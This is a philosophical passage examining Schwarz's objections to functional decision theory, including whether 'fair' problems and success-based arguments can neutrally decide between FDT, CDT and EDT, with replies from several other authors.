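Schwarz says that silence becomes the dominant option for a CDT agent who cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. With his prison terms it is only weakly dominant, since silence is better than confessing if the clone stays silent and just as good if the clone confesses. She will still stay silent if she thinks there is any chance that her clone will. If each of her clone's years matters only half as much to her as one of her own, she will stay silent as long as she thinks the clone is more than about 42 per cent likely to do so.

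Donald needs a different desire. If he is so proud that he would rather see both himself and Stormy suffer than submit, CDT recommends refusing to pay. Stormy can foresee this, so she will usually leave him alone, as she would an FDT agent. But his pride would have to be extreme. If exposure is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000 and she demands $1, revenge must be worth more than $999,999 to him. He would also refuse to pay careless blackmailers whom an FDT agent would pay.

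Heighn objected that Schwarz was changing the problems instead of solving them. Heighn also found the changes ad hoc, because Twinky has to care about her clone while Donald has to be vengeful. James complained that adding things to an agent's utilities abandons the distinction between goals and strategies.

Schwarz replied that changing the problem was the point. He thinks that in many realistic situations, agents who care about others and their own integrity do better for themselves than pure egoists. So to build an agent that does well for itself, he would give it those desires rather than FDT.

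An engineer can reasonably take this advice, because she gets to choose the agent's desires as well as its decision theory. But it doesn't help a selfish Twinky decide what to do, and it doesn't show that CDT agents do better than FDT agents with the same desires. An FDT agent who cared about her clone would stay silent too, and she would also usually get the million in Newcomb's Problem. Schwarz accepts that his caring CDT agent would still take both boxes there, but says such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

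MacAskill suggests applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, as a way to favour cooperation without changing anyone's desires. Confessing would then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperator could still be the right sort of person to be, for example if one faced such dilemmas repeatedly or if other people could tell what sort of person one was.

Schwarz's own proposal doesn't change purely selfish agents, so it doesn't affect his concession that they might do better with FDT in a world like ours. A selfish CDT agent lacks both the concern for others that would keep her silent and the pride that would deter a blackmailer, and people who can predict her will treat her accordingly.

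## Whether "fair" problems give a neutral test

Newcomb's Revenge and the story of Alice and Fred don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim an advantage for FDT only in fair problems. But that claim should persuade people who follow other theories only if they have a reason to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, and Schwarz argues that they have none.

### What makes a problem fair

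Informally, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and her outcome "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems. In the draft that Schwarz refereed, they instead referred to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior" and said that FDT performs at least as well as its rivals and often better.

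Blackmail is a fair problem under the online definition only if "counterfactual" behaviour includes dispositions. Whether Stormy makes a demand depends on what Donald would do if she made one, and if she never does, he never actually pays or refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's Problem fair because the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however the agent arrives at it. Anyone who predictably takes one box will get the million, and agents can choose what they do even if they can't choose which decision procedure they run. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that the predictor was being unfair if she punished an agent because a brain scan showed that he followed CDT.

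Yudkowsky and Soares also exclude rewards and punishments for what an agent would do in a different problem, which rules out Newcomb's Revenge. They apply this rule even where it helps CDT. CDT agents do badly in a game that punishes everyone who takes $100 in some other problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this is no evidence against CDT. The case of Alice and Fred is unfair too, because Alice responded to what FDT recommends rather than to anything Fred would do.

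### Three readings of "depends"

Schwarz's objection is that the definition does not say what kind of dependence it means. Spelled out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do best in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour.
2. An outcome can depend on behaviour evidentially, causally or subjunctively.
3. Which problems are fair, and which agents do best in them, varies with the kind of dependence.
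4. FDT comes out ahead only on a reading that suits FDT, and nobody has given an independent reason to prefer that reading.
5. So FDT's success in fair problems gives followers of CDT or EDT no reason to change their minds.

Almost every outcome also depends partly on luck, so suppose that a problem can still be fair if everyone has the same chances.

On the evidential reading, an outcome depends on an agent's behaviour if the behaviour is evidence about it. Newcomb's Problem is then fair, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. But the termite letter, which MIRI uses against EDT, is fair too. Suppose its sender never makes a mistake. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites and lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. EDT agents pay and FDT agents refuse, so EDT agents do far better. A defender of FDT will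 point out that paying doesn't get rid of termites, but that is a reason to reject the evidential reading, which followers of EDT consider correct.

On the causal reading, Newcomb's Problem is unfair. The outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot affect, and that box is much more likely to be full for one-boxers. Schwarz says causal decision theorists will make the same complaint about every other case in which FDT supposedly does better than CDT. The termite letter is still fair, because a house is equally likely to have termites whatever its owner would do about the letter. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, so neither has an advantage.

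If "depends" means subjunctive dependence in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, then Newcomb's Problem, its transparent version, Blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin are all fair, because the predictor's forecast and the clone's choice both depend on the agent's decision function. FDT agents do at least as well as any other agents in all four. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading like this, but he calls it peculiar and tailored to FDT, and he doubts that FDT agents would win in every fair problem even on that reading.

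"Tailored" is a little harsh, because someone who had never heard of FDT might agree with Yudkowsky and Soares's starting point, that a forecast depends on the choice it forecasts in a way that a disease does not. A causal decision theorist can agree too, but still deny that this kind of dependence should affect what she does now.

MacAskill makes a similar charge in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He calls the argument weak because Yudkowsky and Soares don't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. He thinks they would be begging the question even if they defined it. Followers of CDT believe that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's Problem, so asking which agents get more expected utility leads back to the dispute over how to calculate it.

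### Whether the agents face the same choice

In 2021, while discussing a book by Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, Schwarz extended the objection to "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments in general. These arguments compare how well different agents do, which Schwarz thinks is relevant only if the agents face the same choice. For example, first-class passengers are richer than most economy passengers, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to get rich.

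Ahmed, Schwarz and defenders of FDT use different tests of whether two choices are the same. Ahmed requires the agents to have the same information when they choose. Schwarz requires everything relevant outside their control to be the same, including the contents of the opaque box. Defenders of FDT use a broader test, under which someone who sees a full box and someone who sees an empty one can count as facing the same problem. Schwarz isn't sure what their general rule is.

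The table shows who does better by each test in three of the report's cases, comparing only agents who face the same choice.

| Test of sameness | Newcomb's Problem | Transparent boxes | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: same information | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Those who pay |
| CDT: same facts outside the agent's control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | Those who refuse |
| FDT: same broader type of situation | One-boxers | One-boxers | Those who refuse |

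Each row matches what the theory itself recommends. Someone who picks a test has therefore, at least in these cases, already picked a theory.

Schwarz illustrates the problem with a bet devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. You must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

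If you hear that you will win, the Red Sox pay $2 and the Yankees only $1. If you hear that you will lose, the Red Sox cost you $1 and the Yankees $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox either way. CDT recommends the Yankees, who are still 90 per cent likely to win. Over 100 typical games, the results are:

| | Games where you hear "win" | Games where you hear "lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
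| Always bet on the Red Sox (EDT) | 10, gaining $20 | 90, losing $90 | −$0.70 |
| Always bet on the Yankees (CDT) | 90, gaining $90 | 10, losing $20 | +$0.70 |

Causal decision theorists could now ask EDT's followers why they aren't rich. Ahmed answers that we should judge a bet by what the agent can foresee from her own evidence. Among people who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always do $1 better per game. Schwarz replies that this standard amounts to judging decision rules by whether they conform to EDT, so an argument for EDT that relies on it assumes EDT.

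The example is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Wells explains in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that CDT always recommends betting on the Yankees only if the agent has no expectations about how she will bet. If she expects to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Yankees will lose, and CDT then recommends switching. But Schwarz can make the same point with the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. EDT agents end up much poorer than FDT agents in that case, and Ahmed does not take this as a reason to give up EDT.

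Schwarz admits that his own test isn't neutral either. Ahmed complained that two-boxers have no "non-question-begging justification" for comparing only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Schwarz agrees, but says Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have no such justification for their comparisons either. He concludes "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision rules always beg the question.

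Everyone can accept that a fair comparison should hold fixed whatever the agents' decisions make no difference to. Schwarz thinks an agent's decision makes no difference to what is in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that in the relevant sense it does, so they can agree on the principle and still disagree about which comparisons are fair.

### Whether success can still be evidence

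Wells agrees that the usual argument for one-boxing fails, but thinks success can still be evidence of rationality if everyone has an equal opportunity. He compares Newcomb's Problem with a game in which an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, one-boxers will be richer, but only because of their eyes. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's Problem are rich for a similar reason, since the predictor might look for a brain feature that one-boxers tend to have.

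Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison. They think a predictor who models an agent's reasoning is responding to her decision, whereas someone who looks at her eyes is not. So whether Newcomb's Problem offers equal opportunities is part of the same dispute.

Wells tries to avoid it with a game in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. Before she chooses, she may look at a light that depends partly on the contents and partly on a prediction of whether she will buy. Whether the light is on or off, buying is better news than taking the box for free. An EDT agent knows she would buy if she looked at the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for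 free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

A coin determines the contents, so neither agent starts with an advantage, and Wells concludes that EDT is wrong. This may be a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't help us choose between CDT and FDT. The coin doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent would also take the box for free and gain $1,000.

Ahmed has replied that the agents are not in the same position even here, because an EDT agent expects to follow EDT later and a CDT agent expects to follow CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that this reply is fair, since one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations in Newcomb's Problem. In another game he describes, EDT agents average 42 units of utility and followers of one version of CDT average 127. Cutting one prize from 400 units to less than 60 makes the EDT agents do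 better, although that prize is irrelevant to the only choice on which the two theories disagree.

Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use arguments from success. He suspects the same of any theory that evaluates a choice only by what can still happen from that point on. He excludes theories like FDT, which Levinstein and Soares defend. An FDT agent also considers how her disposition affects which choices she faces, so she can consistently argue from average success. But consistency doesn't make the argument neutral. Weatherson also thinks there are other objections to such theories, especially when a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

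In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow suggests that causal decision theorists should look at the wealth an agent creates rather than the wealth she ends up with. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's Problem is right 90 per cent of the time. One-boxers average $900,000, but would have averaged $901,000 if they had taken both boxes with everything else unchanged. Two-boxers average $101,000, but would have averaged $100,000 if they had taken only one. By this standard, each two-boxer creates $1,000 and each one-boxer forgoes $1,000.

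This gives two-boxers a coherent way to connect rationality with success. It won't persuade a one-boxer, who thinks she secured the million by choosing as she did. Gallow's 2019 draft presents the argument as a dialogue, and its two characters agree to disagree on this point.

### How FDT's defenders can reply

Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that their opponents have no neutral test either, since each theory has its own notion of dominance. They also say it begs the question to dismiss FDT's success on the grounds that Newcomb's Problem rewards irrationality. This objection is no argument against a new theory when the rationality of one-boxing is in dispute, though it might be reasonable against a theory already known to give bad advice elsewhere, as they think EDT does.

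This is a good answer to anyone who thinks CDT wins by default. Schwarz doesn't disagree with it, since he admits that his own test begs the question. But the answer gives Yudkowsky and Soares no positive argument for FDT.

They also say they know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically gets less utility than a rival. They hope that someone will eventually define fairness formally, and that a single theory will then match or beat all others in every fair problem. Until then, their claim is hard to assess, because they judge by their own intuition whether an apparent counterexample is fair.

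An example of the difficulty is the game whose host punishes anyone who acts like a copied FDT agent. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares call this game intuitively unfair to the FDT agent, who always loses. They would compare her result with a CDT agent's in a game against a copy of himself. But they don't know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether one always exists.

Their definition gives the opposite result if it is read literally, with subjunctive dependence. The copy's action depends on the same function as the FDT agent's, so nothing outside that function affects her outcome, and the game is fair to her. A CDT agent's outcome depends on the copy's action as well as his own, so the game is unfair to him, although he is the one who might win.

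One possible repair to the definition would require the host to treat each player according to a copy or forecast of that player. Newcomb's predictor meets this requirement, and everyone would lose a game that punished people for acting like their own copies. The repair would also exclude Alice, because she responds to one particular theory. But a two-boxer could accept the repair and still insist that people with different amounts in their boxes face different choices.

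Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, proposed a more precise measure, which judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities the agent had before the problem began. MacAskill objected that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that she prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so she would choose hummus.

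Demski also thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and should then judge them on how they handle that whole process. This could be the general rule Schwarz was looking for. Two agents would face the same problem if the same process led to their situations, even if one now sees a million dollars and the other an empty box. But Schwarz thinks how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, so he has no reason to adopt the rule.

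### What else could decide between the theories

Schwarz relies on intuition when he says that Donald should pay a dollar to escape ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it seems odd to refuse a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived, or to leave $1,000 behind when both boxes are visibly full. They think these choices look less odd once one asks how the whole world would differ if the decision function gave a different output. Both sides therefore give intuition some weight, but they disagree about how much.

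MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the most utility. He argues that FDT violates it in a case where the agent must choose between two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent knows the bomb is in it. Demski replies that this is the best policy given the probabilities that define the problem. A defender of FDT can therefore reject the principle, but most people would find it obvious before hearing about any decision theory.

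In his referee report, Schwarz also pointed to representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences. He asked which of CDT's conditions Yudkowsky and Soares reject. They say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce can be adapted to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it. Joyce's theorem requires that when an agent supposes she will do something, she remains coherent and supposes that she does it. But in Blackmail, if FDT recommended refusing, Stormy would probably make no demand, so Donald would have nothing to refuse. A theorem for FDT would show what its followers are committed to, but people could still disagree about whether to accept those commitments.

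*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a post from the rationalist community, denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language. Schwarz doesn't go that far. He thinks Donald should pay, and he can be right about that even if he has no argument that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.
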